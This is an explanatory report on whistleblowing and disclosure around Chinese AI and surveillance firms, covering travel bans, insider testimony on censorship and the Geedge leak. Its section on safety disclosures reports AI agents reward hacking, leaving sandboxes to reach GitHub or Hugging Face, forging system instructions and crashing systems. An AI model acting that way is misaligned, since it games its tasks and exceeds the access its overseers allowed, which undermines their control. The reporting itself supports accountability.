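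In June 2022 a court sentenced the client to 18 months in prison (The Independent, *Man gets 18-month term for sex assault of Alibaba employee*). Zhou had lost her job almost seven months earlier.

Alibaba dismissed eleven people, including Zhou, for making or spreading the accusation. Yet the company had promised not to retaliate in the code of ethics it filed with the American securities regulator in 2014. It could answer that it had punished false statements and breaches of confidentiality, and some of the facts are still in dispute. But in Zhou's dismissal letter, it also cited a post on an internal forum against her. Employees could reasonably conclude that complaining quietly may achieve nothing and that complaining openly may get them fired, even if they never speak to a journalist.

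An AI engineer with a complaint about a government project would probably fare worse than Zhou, who had accused a company and its client. Censors largely let people discuss her case, which Fortune called an unusual concession. Posts under one hashtag about her dismissal drew more than 680 million views. A state newspaper criticised Alibaba's slow response, and the Communist Party's anti-corruption body warned companies about forced drinking at business dinners. This public pressure got results after two weeks of internal complaints had failed. If the complaint were about a surveillance product for the police, censors would have a strong reason to stop such pressure from building.

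This is a single case, and Alibaba's new hotline may work better than what came before. The Future of Life Institute found no figures from Alibaba on how many reports it receives or what happens to them.

### What Chinese laboratories disclose about safety incidents

Chinese developers must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but they have no general duty to tell the public. American federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either. Outsiders therefore rely largely on the technical papers that developers publish about their models. Colville, an analyst at the think tank ASPI, reviewed these papers in 2026 for the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*.

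Many of the admissions concern reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well on a task. Developers usually test AI agents in a sandbox, an environment closed off from other systems, and an agent may look outside it for the answers. DeepSeek, which has disclosed the most, reported that its model found a way to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, after other routes had failed. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. Xiaomi and Z.ai have reported agents that used the network access in their sandboxes to search for answers elsewhere.

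Other laboratories' disclosures have gaps. Moonshot wrote that its Kimi K3 model sometimes crashed the company's systems in early testing, but did not mention that the model tended to leave its sandbox. When the American start-up Frontier Security tested K3 in a misconfigured sandbox in August, the model immediately accessed GitHub. MiniMax has written openly about problems such as reward hacking in mathematical proofs, but has not said whether its models try to leave their sandboxes.

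Competitors sometimes publish information that a developer leaves out. In September, Alibaba researchers compared their Qwen3.8 with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, though Qwen3.8 also tried. They did not measure whether any attempts succeeded.

No Chinese laboratory has disclosed, and no outside tester has shown, that a Chinese model broke out of a properly secured sandbox or caused an incident in another organisation's systems. OpenAI's agents did both during a cybersecurity test, when they escaped and got into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hugging Face made the incident public before OpenAI published its own account. Colville argues that developers and victims in China are less likely to disclose such an incident because reports go through the authorities.

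The removal of Z.ai's list of software vulnerabilities suggests that even a company that wants to publish may not be free to. Z.ai had published a list of flaws found by GLM-5.3 and stated that all of them were already public. The list later disappeared from its website, which now refers to state vulnerability databases for future findings. Chinese rules control how companies and researchers disclose such flaws. Governments have good reason to restrict disclosure of unfixed flaws, which attackers can exploit, but that reason is much weaker when the flaws are already public. Colville sees the change as a sign that such disclosures are at the government's mercy, but he doesn't report an order to remove the list, so Z.ai may have acted out of caution.

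DeepSeek has the lowest possible whistleblowing score, yet its technical papers disclose the most about its model's faults, so a company can be open about such faults without disclosing how staff can report them. But managers decide what goes into a technical paper. If they left out a serious incident, the public would probably learn of it only from an engineer who had seen the logs.

### Limits on travel abroad

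Exit restrictions, which are official or employer measures that stop a person from leaving the country, can prevent an engineer from speaking out from abroad. In China they have long applied to senior officials, nuclear scientists and executives of state companies. Since 2025, journalists have reported them at private AI companies too. Most of what is known comes from people who spoke anonymously to foreign journalists, and the government has not published a list of those affected.

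The first reports came in March 2025, when *The Wall Street Journal* wrote that officials were warning AI leaders and researchers to avoid the United States. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* describes these as warnings rather than a formal ban. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal technical progress, or that US authorities might detain them as leverage in negotiations. The same month, according to NDTV, the technology site *The Information* reported that DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, was holding the passports of key employees, especially in research and development. The Decoder noted that it was unclear how many people this affected and whether the company or the government had ordered it.

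*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, reported that by May 2026 people in advanced AI work needed official permission to travel if the government considered them strategically important. They include founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Officials choose them by their importance to the country, not only by rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not always need approval. Bloomberg did not report that private firms were holding passports, so the DeepSeek report of 2025 may describe a separate measure. In *China restricts travel for top AI talent*, Nusca (2026) described the focus on AI and the reach into the private sector as new.

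In September the requirement spread to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who now need approval even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), also from Bloomberg. It is unclear whether the rule covers the families of everyone on the list. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions in May, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology did not respond in May or September.

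The authorities have also stopped particular people from leaving China. Manus, an AI company that started in China and moved to Singapore, agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2 billion. While Chinese officials investigated the deal, they barred two Manus co-founders from leaving the country, according to the *Financial Times*. The government later told Meta to undo the purchase.

The *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (Sinocism, 2026), which took effect on 15 September 2026, lets central government departments bar citizens from leaving China if they break export control or technology trade rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. It sets no maximum length for these exit bans, but people who commit offences abroad that endanger national security face a ban of six months to three years after they return. The authorities must give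 written reasons and explain how to challenge the decision, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation.

Officials deny that this is a general restriction on technology workers. In Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026), the National Immigration Administration said that the rules do not affect ordinary tourism, study or business. Song and Guan, writing for the law firm Han Kun, argue that the technology provision requires an actual violation, so the authorities can't ban someone from leaving merely because of their job or employer. Their reading fits the regulation's text, but the approval system that Bloomberg describes does select people based on their work, and it seems to operate separately from the regulation.

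Critics worry about how officials will use the rules' wording. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said in ETV Bharat's *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security* (2026) that China now defines national security so broadly that people could easily face exit bans without the promised notice. Chong Ja Ian, of the National University of Singapore, said in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will understand the rules' scope only once there are cases.

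None of these reports mentions whistleblowers, and the measures appear intended to keep technology and talent in China. But they would also affect an insider who hoped to leave before speaking out. Anyone on the approval list needs government permission to travel, and officials may refuse it without suspecting whistleblowing. If relatives also need permission, they may have to stay behind. An engineer who had already sent technical files to a foreign reporter might also face an exit ban if officials treated this as an illegal export of technology.

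The people who know most about a company's strongest models are probably the most likely to be on the travel-restriction list. A junior tester may still be free to travel, but is less likely to know what managers decided about a failed test.

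## Insiders who described surveillance and censorship systems in China

Several people who built or ran surveillance and censorship systems in China have described them publicly, most after leaving the job and some only after leaving the country. Their work included face recognition, automatic speech transcription and databases for tracking people, though none of them worked on the most capable AI models. The state was usually either the customer or the source of the orders, so a complaint through a state channel would have gone to the people responsible.

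### Emotion recognition in Xinjiang police stations

In May 2021 a software engineer told the BBC's *Panorama* that he had installed cameras in police stations in Xinjiang, the north-western region where China is believed to have detained up to a million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority. Software connected to the cameras tried to recognise emotions in people's faces, and he said the authorities were testing it on Uyghurs. According to The Independent's *China tests AI ‘emotion-detection’ software on Uighur Muslims*, he placed the camera three metres from each person and said the system was like a lie detector but far more advanced. The New Arab's *Chinese authorities testing 'emotion-recognition' technology on Muslim Uighurs* (2021) adds that the software showed in a pie chart how anxious a person seemed.

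The engineer also described the restraint chairs that police in Xinjiang use, which lock a person's wrists and ankles in metal. Anyone in such a chair has reason to look anxious, so even software that measured anxiety perfectly would reveal little about guilt.

As evidence, he showed the BBC photographs of five Uyghurs and said the government had tested the system on them. The pictures suggest that he had access to images of detainees, but they can't prove that a camera analysed anyone's emotions. The public evidence is mainly his testimony and these pictures, and the BBC is not known to have confirmed the tests through a contract or a second witness.

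He feared for his safety, so the BBC withheld his name, and he did not name his employer. Omitting the employer probably left investigators with more possible suspects, because they could not start from one company's staff list. It also meant nobody could ask the company for a response or put pressure on it. The photographs may have reduced the number of suspects if officials ever learned which five people they showed.

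According to ActuIA, a French site about AI, China's embassy in London would not discuss the tests and said only that China guarantees the political and social rights of all ethnic groups. No change in Xinjiang's policing is known to have followed. It is not publicly known what happened to the engineer afterwards or whether he has relatives in China.

### Liu Lipeng's work logs

Liu Lipeng had more evidence than the engineer because he had saved the instructions he received. He joined the censorship department of Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, in early 2011. Made in China Journal's *Me and My Censor* (2025) describes an exhausting job that paid 2,000 yuan a month, with 11-hour day shifts and 13-hour night shifts. During breaks he got around China's internet firewall and explored foreign cities on Google Earth. He also used Weibo as a member of the public, under the name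 "Ordinary Fascist".

Liu collected the orders that managers gave the censors for each shift. A typical document was a couple of pages long and listed the banned topics and what the censors should do with posts about them. China Digital Times' *Documents Show How Weibo Filters Sensitive News* quotes his estimate that he had most of the department's internal orders from April 2011 to late 2014. He wanted people to be able to study them.

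He gave the logs to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press freedom group in New York. CPJ (2016) published a report on them and did not name him, because he feared repercussions. It quoted him as saying he had left Weibo because he felt the job was "maleficent". A representative of Sina, Weibo's parent company, said the company did not verify unofficial documents, and a spokeswoman at the Beijing headquarters said nobody there could answer questions. CPJ warned readers in the accompanying interview, *Read and delete* (2016), that it could not verify his account.

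Outsiders can partly check logs like these without the company's help. If an order for one night names a topic, researchers can look for posts on that topic that disappeared the same night. CPJ's report discusses the standoff over press freedom at the newspaper *Southern Weekly*, a well-known event that researchers can compare with the orders. Outsiders cannot check the engineer's account of the emotion-recognition cameras in this way because the police stations were closed to them.

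The completeness of the set could also have exposed Liu. Any censor might have copied the orders from a single shift, but only someone who stayed for more than three years was likely to have a set from 2011 to 2014. The job was badly paid and had long hours, so few people may have stayed that long.

Liu stayed in China for about four years after the report. He moved to the United States in 2020 after realising that the monitoring introduced during the coronavirus outbreak would expose him to political retaliation, according to Radio Free Asia's *Former Chinese Censor Calls on Social Media Users to Stand Up*. He published the logs in full and gave interviews under his own name only after he had left. He could now openly accuse the government of forcing private companies to crack down on dissent, and he urged others not to censor themselves.

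CPJ seems to have kept its promise of confidentiality, since no punishment of Liu or his relatives has come to light. He remains a public source, and *A Day in the Life of an Internet Censor* (Yi-Ling Liu, 2026), an extract from a book, tells his story. Weibo is not known to have changed its practices because of him. The clearest result is the record of the orders, which researchers can still use more than a decade after they went out.

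### Automated censorship at ByteDance

Liu's logs contain orders that people carried out by hand. A former employee of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and its Chinese version, Douyin, described how engineers automated much of that work. Using the pseudonym Li An, the employee told the story to Lu in *I helped build ByteDance's censorship machine*, which the technology site Protocol published in 2021.

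Li An worked on a central team that built tools for the company's moderators, about 20,000 of whom were in China. One tool let a moderator submit a video clip and search the database for similar ones. As of early 2020, the team's technology supported moderation both in China and abroad, including on TikTok.

The livestream system first transcribed the speech in a stream. Algorithms compared the transcript with a long list of sensitive words, names and dates, and language-processing models helped decide whether the stream was risky enough for a person to watch. When a speaker used a listed term, a moderator received the clip and a transcript marked where the term appeared. The moderator could then end the stream and could also suspend or delete the account.

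The list changed constantly because the Cyberspace Administration sometimes sent ByteDance more than 100 directives a day. The company's Content Quality Center passed them on to the relevant teams and drew up special lists before dates such as the anniversary of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. State media, government agencies and some very popular influencers were exempt from censorship.

Political speech made up a tiny fraction of what the moderators deleted. Most of the rest was material such as pornography, swearing, unauthorised sales and copyright breaches. But the company most feared missing a political post, and an outage of a few minutes made the staff nervous.

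Moderators repeatedly asked Li An's team for an algorithm that would detect when someone was speaking Uyghur and cut off the stream. The moderators could not understand Uyghur and did not want to be blamed for missing something that officials might call separatism. They already told people who spoke minority languages or dialects to switch to Mandarin, and ended the stream of anyone who refused, whatever the person was saying.

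The team decided not to build the detector because it had too little Uyghur speech data and moderators were already watching the most popular streams closely. Li An does not describe the decision as a moral refusal. Distaste may have played some part, since many colleagues felt uneasy and talked openly about how their work helped censorship, but they also felt powerless to change this. Li An had hoped to let a little more speech through but found that one engineer had very limited influence.

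Technical objections are safer than moral ones under authoritarian rule, because an engineer who says the data are inadequate does not sound like a dissident. But they are also weaker, because the main reason for not building the tool would disappear if ByteDance later collected enough Uyghur speech.

Lu's article contains no reply from ByteDance. Other evidence supports Li An's account of the system's scale. ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, puts ByteDance's workforce at more than 100,000 and the share of moderators at over 20%, which is consistent with the figure of 20,000. ChinaFile's *II. Service-Level Censorship* cites a 2019 Chinese news report that the company had more than 3,000 censors in a single city. The story of the Uyghur detector depends on Li An's testimony.

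The pseudonym gave Li An only limited protection from ByteDance. The team had about 50 product staff and between 100 and 150 engineers, so the company could narrow its search to at most about 200 people and then rule out those who still worked there. No retaliation is publicly known, and Li An did not say whether any relatives were at risk. The article is not known to have changed anything at ByteDance. The company had cut its Chinese engineers' access to TikTok and other overseas products the year before, during a dispute with the United States over data.

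### The resignation at Huawei in Denmark

ByteDance's engineers decided against technology that would have recognised Uyghurs by their speech. Another Chinese company had tested face recognition for the same purpose. The test report, dated 8 January 2018, covers software from the Chinese firm Megvii running on cameras, servers, storage and a cloud platform from Huawei, the telecommunications company. According to the *Washington Post* story excerpted by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2020), the system could scan a crowd, estimate each person's age, sex and ethnicity, and alert the police when it detected a Uyghur.

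IPVM, an American research firm that studies surveillance products, found the report on Huawei's public European website, even though Huawei had marked it confidential. No insider leaked it. IPVM's *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* appeared on 8 December 2020 together with the *Post*'s story. The report's page went offline shortly after the *Post* asked Huawei about it. Huawei said that this was only a test that had not been used in the real world, and that it did not sell systems that identify people by ethnicity. The *Post* then reported that Huawei's site indicated work with four other companies on products advertised as able to track ethnicity. Huawei promised to investigate further.

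Tommy Zwicky, a former journalist, had been vice president of communications at Huawei's Danish office for six months. When a correspondent asked him on Twitter to explain the face recognition story, he seems to have replied that he could not, and that this was why he had resigned. ScandAsia's *Huawei’s Danish Communication Manager quits his job after revelations regarding face recognition* reports that he later deleted the reply. He told VICE, in *Senior Huawei Executive Resigns Over Muslim-Tracking Technology*, that he had left because of how the company handled the matter.

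Zwicky added no facts about the technology, so he was not quite a whistleblower, but he objected publicly by giving his reason for leaving. This was fairly safe because he lived in Denmark, where Chinese police could not detain him for embarrassing a national champion. There is also no indication that he had relatives in China.

He did face minor consequences. BBC's *Huawei* reports that his boss called him a low-level manager and that the company disputed his title, although Huawei's Danish chief had praised him publicly when he took the job. Even in a democracy, his employment contract, which ran until February, prevented him from discussing his decision further.

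His resignation came a week after the French footballer Antoine Griezmann ended his sponsorship deal with Huawei over the same report. The BBC learned that around 2019 some Western employees had asked head office about Huawei's work for the authorities in Xinjiang and felt that they never received a satisfactory reply.

### Engineers from Xinjiang and an official from Gansu

*Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press investigation from September 2025, contains better-checked testimony on surveillance in Xinjiang than the BBC published in 2021. Kang spoke to three engineers who had worked for the Xinjiang government. Two asked for anonymity because they feared for family in China. The third, Nureli Abliz, is now in Germany and spoke under his own name.

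The engineers described meetings held after the deadly riots in Xinjiang in July 2009. Officials at the meetings concluded that the police had missed the danger because they could not identify the Uyghurs whom the government regarded as separatists, terrorists or religious extremists. The region's databases were not connected, so the government set out to combine data from banks, railways, phone companies and other sources. Officials also demanded complete information on suspicious people and their relatives going back three generations. At a trade show in 2015, Abliz saw a product from Landasoft, a Chinese company that had sold IBM's police software. Landasoft advertised the product as a way to detain extremists before they caused trouble.

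Landasoft's software later powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which built files on much of Xinjiang's population, attached labels such as "studied abroad" and flagged people for detention. Administrators questioned people, calculated risk scores and decided whom to detain. In one week of 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious, and the authorities detained most of them. Abliz said that officers heard that computers could not lie, so they often followed the software's instructions without question.

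Kang could compare these recollections with government contracts, a leaked copy of the software and internal company emails. FIPA, which reposted the agency's explanation of its methods, says that over 20,000 Landasoft emails were leaked and that the intermediary who supplied them would not be named for fear of retribution. Some of the emails show Landasoft's engineers rushing to fix a bug so that hundreds of people labelled high-risk could go free, which supports Abliz's claim that the software was far from perfect. Landasoft did not respond to Kang. The Xinjiang government denied large-scale abuses and said that it used surveillance against terrorism and crime.

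Most of the visible consequences were in the United States, where the suppliers are. The biotechnology company Thermo Fisher marketed DNA kits to Chinese police on its website as suited to minorities such as Uyghurs and Tibetans until Kang's agency contacted it in August 2025. Value the Markets' *Lawmakers and activists call for action after AP reveals US tech role* reports that Senator Josh Hawley expected Congress would eventually have to subpoena technology companies. There is no known comparable pressure on the Chinese police.

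Ma Ruilin, who spoke out in early 2026, was a Communist Party official, not an engineer, but he had helped design a surveillance database. In 2008 he worked on a register of mosques in Gansu province that listed their locations, clerics and congregation sizes. Ma, who belongs to the Hui, a Muslim minority, told The New York Times in *‘I’m Free’* (2026) that he had thought the register would help the government understand religious life in the province. The authorities later put facial recognition cameras at mosque entrances and recorded who came, how often and with whom. Ma wore a motorcycle helmet to hide from the cameras when he went to pray.

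Developers may recognise his problem, because the harm came years after the design, when he no longer controlled its use. He did object to some policies from within. In 2022, when officials decided to demolish a historic mosque in Lanzhou, he argued that this might provoke a backlash from Muslims. Like the objection about a lack of data at ByteDance, this one could be raised without questioning the policy's purpose.

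CNN also interviewed Ma, in a story that WTOP News carried as *Un denunciante chino revela cómo su Gobierno espía a los ciudadanos* (2026). The reporters confirmed through documents, photographs and phone records that he had been a mid-level official, but could not independently verify his claims. He now works in restaurants in New York.

Outsiders can learn some of what the police buy from procurement records, without any insider taking a risk. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) describes a study by C4ADS, an American research group, that examined more than 300,000 such records from Chinese agencies and companies for surveillance projects in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. These records can reveal the equipment and its buyer, but probably not that officers were afraid to disobey the software, which has to come from someone who was there.

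### Pressure on relatives

Leaving China protects a whistleblower better than the people who stay behind. Roman Rozhavsky, a counterintelligence official at the FBI, told CNN that China's methods against critics in the United States include threatening their families. The FBI works for a rival government, and China has denied carrying out illegal activities abroad. But Freedom House has independently reached a similar conclusion, and its research director, Yana Gorokhovskaia, listed physical and digital pressure on families among China's tactics.

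Freedom House recorded 1,219 incidents between 2014 and 2024 in which governments acted across borders to silence people, and attributed almost a quarter of them to China. The count covers only physical incidents, such as assaults and detentions. Gorokhovskaia told ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, that threats to relatives, which researchers call coercion by proxy, are harder to trace and confirm. The scale of the pressure on families is therefore unknown.

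UHRP's *How China's transnational surveillance is isolating Uyghur families* describes how contact between Uyghurs abroad and their families collapsed starting in 2016–17. A Chinese government database that leaked in 2020 listed communication with relatives overseas as a reason for internment. A Uyghur insider who has left China may therefore be unable to warn their family before speaking out, or to find out afterwards whether anyone has suffered for it.

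The threat of retaliation can affect what people say even if officials never carry it out. Zeng Jiajun, a former censorship worker, told AFP in 2022 that he felt safe in California and did not expect the Chinese government to try to silence him there. His parents, who were still in China, were less sure and wanted him to be careful about what he said (The Jakarta Post, 2022). No public report describes retaliation against them or against relatives of the other insiders discussed here. This is only mildly reassuring, since a family under pressure has good reason to keep quiet.

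Withholding a source's name protects relatives only until officials identify the source. Getting relatives out of the country first is safer, but few people can do it. Ma's wife took their two daughters to New York State in 2023, when she became a visiting scholar at a university there. He followed in February 2024 and gave his interviews about two years later, though he still saw a risk to his family. Leading AI researchers may find it hard to get their families out first, because some executives' spouses and children now need official permission even for a short trip abroad.

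## The leak of files from Geedge Networks

The insiders who described Chinese surveillance publicly relied mostly on memory or a limited set of files. Far more evidence came out in September 2025, when source code and more than 100,000 internal documents leaked from Geedge Networks, a Chinese company that sells internet filtering and monitoring systems to governments. Nobody has publicly established who copied the files, so the source may have been a whistleblower or an outside hacker.

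Computer scientist Fang Binxing, often called the father of China's national internet filter, the Great Firewall, founded Geedge in 2018 and became its chief scientist. According to Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak*, many of its engineers, including the chief technology officer, came from the MESA Lab, a group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences that helped develop the firewall. Geedge's main product, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, operates inside the network of a phone or internet company. It uses deep packet inspection, examining data in transit to work out which site or app a person is using, and can then block the connection.

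### How the files became public

Someone probably copied the files in late November 2024, judging by the timestamps that the security firm S2W analysed in *Geedge Networks Leak* (2025). InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, learned of them around December, according to Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025). It then spent most of a year reviewing them with Amnesty International, Justice For Myanmar, the Tor Project (which makes software for anonymous browsing) and journalists from Germany, Austria, the Netherlands and Canada. According to IJ4EU, which supports cross-border journalism in Europe, the work was slow because most of the material was in Chinese and much of it was screenshots, so the team had to translate it and make it searchable before anyone could investigate.

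The first reports of the leak appeared by 9 September 2025. On 11 September, Enlace Hacktivista, a collective that publishes leaked data, released the raw files. In *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026) put the total at 572 gibibytes, or a little over 600 gigabytes. About four-fifths of that is a repository of installable software packages. The company's and laboratory's internal documents, such as wiki pages and bug reports, take up about 50 gibibytes, and the laboratory's source code takes up another 60.

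### What Geedge had deployed, tested and planned

The evidence is strongest for the filtering systems that Geedge installed abroad. InterSecLab found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, and with a fifth government it could not identify. Kazakhstan was the first foreign customer, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes*. Geedge began work in Ethiopia around 2021, after war broke out in the Tigray region, and in Pakistan and Myanmar in 2023. In Myanmar it helped the military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. According to the files, Geedge hardware was in the data centres of Frontiir, an internet provider there, but Frontiir denied helping with censorship or surveillance.

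Pakistan is the best-documented case. Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025) cites an internal status page dated 8 December 2023, which places the system at two telephone exchanges, an internet gateway in Karachi and a landing station for undersea cables. The page also records 650,000 web address entries. The system can show operators which phone and SIM card were used to visit a website, and it can block virtual private networks (VPNs), which people use to get around censorship.

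Some other features were still on trial. Global Voices describes a project in Xinjiang, starting in 2022, to test Cyber Narrator, software that graphs a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and browsing. Another feature sent an alert when a watched person entered a certain area, changed SIM card or made an international call. Geedge also developed a way to block Psiphon, a tool for evading censorship, for Myanmar. It tested the method for Ethiopia but had not fully deployed it, according to Lantern, a project that extracts findings from the leak for developers of anti-censorship tools. Jamestown Foundation's *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* notes that foreign customers can receive features first tested in China through software updates, so a successful feature can spread quickly.

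The AI work was at an earlier stage. *China’s Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) analyses minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams. The researchers were exploring how large language models could combine location histories, social ties and browsing into profiles of people deemed "harmful", to anticipate what they might do next and with whom. The New York Times reported on the analysis in 2026 and, according to LatestLY's *China’s ‘Hydra-Style’ AI Surveillance System Could Predict Future Government Critics*, described attempts to link people's movements with the films they watched and the books they read. The work "appears to be in the research stage", according to a passage quoted by the news aggregator Feedbagel.

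Geedge also ran short of computing power. The 2024 files mention "GPU limitations", meaning too few of the chips that run large AI models. The team then turned back towards knowledge graphs, which store facts and the links between them and need much less computing. It also looked for better ways to train models on the Nvidia A800 chips it already had. Benson and Goldstein attribute the change largely to American export controls, and recommend stricter ones. The timing fits that explanation, but a team might also drop language models because they were expensive or made poor predictions. The files end in 2024, so they don't show whether Geedge later overcame these problems.

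Benson and Goldstein say the system's current capabilities are unclear and describe no case in which police acted on one of its predictions. They warn that even an inaccurate system could do harm by marking innocent people as future dissidents.

### How reviewers authenticated the files

Geedge and Fang did not respond to the journalists, and neither did the authorities in the customer countries. The reviewers therefore had to compare the files with records that the company did not control. Amnesty International used open sources to confirm meetings described in the files. Trade records showed that a Chinese state-owned company had shipped a particular model of server to a firm in Pakistan, and similar servers appear in screenshots from the Pakistani system. Thales, a French company whose licensing software Geedge used, confirmed that Geedge was a client but said the software had nothing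 to do with surveillance.

The strongest test of the leak's authenticity was presented in August 2026 at USENIX Security, an academic conference. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) assembled the leaked source code into a working copy of the Tiangou gateway and ran it. They looked for traits that other software would be unlikely to share, such as its custom way of generating random numbers and its quirks in reading network traffic. These traits matched the behaviour of the real Great Firewall. It is very hard to believe that a forger worked out these details from outside and then built a functioning censorship product around them.

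The Geedge code matches only part of the firewall. One way the firewall blocks a website is to send a false answer when someone's computer looks up the site's address. Outside researchers had identified three systems that do this, and Cimpanu (2026) reports in *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* that the Geedge code matched one of them. Other suppliers presumably built the rest.

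Genuine code also doesn't prove that every document leaked with it is genuine, because someone could add false minutes to a real archive. There is no particular reason to suspect this here. But the claims about predicting dissent depend on minutes and progress reports, which outsiders can't run and test as they can code, so these claims are less certain than those about the firewall.

Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working domain names (website addresses) from the leaked files and tested whether each was blocked in China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. About 319,000 were blocked in at least one country, and 94% of those were missing from the two lists that censorship researchers most often use. This helps people who measure censorship, but it is weak evidence that the files are authentic, because few of the files are blocking lists and many of the names seem to come from monitoring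 ordinary traffic. In China the leaked domains were about four times as likely to be blocked as those on a list of popular sites, but in Pakistan they were slightly less likely.

### An insider or a hacker?

Daily Security Review, a trade publication, reports that the collective Enlace Hacktivista received the data from an anonymous source. It is unclear whether the publishers knew the source's identity and promised to keep it confidential, or never knew it.

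In *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1* (2025), the security company DomainTools makes a case for both an insider and an outside attacker. The range of material and the consistent file names could indicate an insider with privileged access, perhaps a systems administrator or subcontractor, who copied files carefully over a long period. DomainTools also argues that the variety of systems could indicate a skilled outside group, such as a foreign state, that exploited badly configured equipment. Breadth of access fits both explanations, so it does little to show which is right. DomainTools may also have examined only part of the release, since it counts just over 7,000 files, while Sheffey and colleagues count about 400,000 after unpacking the archives.

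The release also contains 14 loose Word files, with names such as "Schedule" and "chat", that look like they came from an employee's own computer. The employee could have copied them, but so could a hacker who had broken into that computer and used its saved passwords to download everything else.

The source's legal position would depend partly on whether they were an insider or an outside hacker. Whistleblower laws generally protect people who learn of wrongdoing through their work, so a hacker could expect little protection even in a democracy. In China the distinction would probably matter less, because an insider who gave these files to foreigners could also face charges over state secrets or trade secrets. It would matter more if the source had left China and needed help abroad.

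Knowing who leaked the files would also give some indication of the motive. An employee with a troubled conscience, an employee with a grudge and a foreign intelligence service might all take the same files, but the intelligence service would have the most reason to withhold some or add others.

The leak is weak evidence that Chinese engineers object to building such systems. If an insider leaked the files, at least one person at Geedge or the laboratory was willing to take an enormous risk, but the motive may have been a grievance about pay. If a hacker took them, the leak is no evidence of dissent among the staff.

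Geedge's managers may also not know whether the files came from an employee or a hacker. Unless the company can show that an outsider broke in, everyone who could reach its wiki, bug tracker and code in late November 2024 is a suspect, and an innocent engineer could suffer for a hack. But if the source does work there, the possibility of a hack offers that person some protection.

### The i-Soon and GoLaxy files

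Internal files from two other Chinese contractors leaked at around the same time. i-Soon, based in Shanghai, sold hacking services to Chinese government agencies. In February 2024 more than 500 of its documents appeared on GitHub, according to Krebs on Security's *New Leak Shows Business Side of China’s APT Menace* (2024). GoLaxy, based in Beijing, uses social media data to profile people, then tries to influence them through AI personas, fake accounts that adapt to their targets. It claims to have worked for Chinese intelligence and the military. Like Geedge, it grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

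| | i-Soon | GoLaxy | Geedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Became public | February 2024 | August 2025 | September 2025 |
| Material | Marketing slides, staff chats and records of state hacking work | Internal documents on profiling and AI-driven propaganda | More than 100,000 documents, plus source code |
| Source | Unconfirmed; commentators disagree | Benson and Goldstein say only that their team uncovered the files | Unconfirmed; an insider or a hacker |
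| Main known results | American criminal charges against staff in 2025 | A public archive and calls for more research | Reports on customers, and a technical match with the Great Firewall |

Commentators disagreed about the source of the i-Soon leak. Security Boulevard's *PRC State Hacking* (2024) blamed a disgruntled insider, while the headline of Schneier on Security's *China Surveillance Company Hacked* (2024) called it a hack. The files include candid conversations between employees, whom Security Boulevard described as underpaid, overworked and angry. Unhappy employees had a motive to leak the files, but the files would contain their complaints even if an outsider had taken them.

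In March 2025 the US Justice Department announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. The investigation may have drawn on much besides the i-Soon leak, but the case shows that a leak about a contractor can be followed by legal trouble for individual employees, not only for the company.

The GoLaxy files reached the public through researchers who chose what to emphasise and put their names to the analysis. Vanderbilt University later opened an archive, Goldstein's *The GoLaxy Documents*, so that others could examine the files. In *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), the university publicised its researchers' appeal for urgent academic work on AI-driven influence campaigns. The researchers were accountable for their interpretation, but neither their analysis nor the archive established where the files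 came from.

### The value of raw files and the people named in them

The release of the raw Geedge files let researchers do some work that the first investigations had not attempted. When the files came out, Wu noted that nobody had yet carefully analysed the source code. Without public access to that code, Ablove and colleagues might not have been able to connect Geedge's product to the Great Firewall, and other researchers would have found it harder to check the result. Developers of censorship-evasion tools can also search the code for weaknesses. According to Cimpanu, the academics found much of the code poorly built, including core parts written in a way that makes memory errors likely.

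Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall* describes the leak as a rare opportunity for Washington to counter "digital authoritarianism" through technical analysis, economic measures and diplomacy. But anyone can download the code, including governments that want to censor.

The leak most directly harms the people who appear in the files. DomainTools found usernames, employers and editing histories in the documents, and linked dozens of usernames to particular roles. It warned that engineers and researchers could face public shaming, sanctions or approaches from foreign intelligence services. Yet it also described how investigators could add to the data with facial recognition and searches for reused passwords, which would go well beyond holding a company to account for what it sold.

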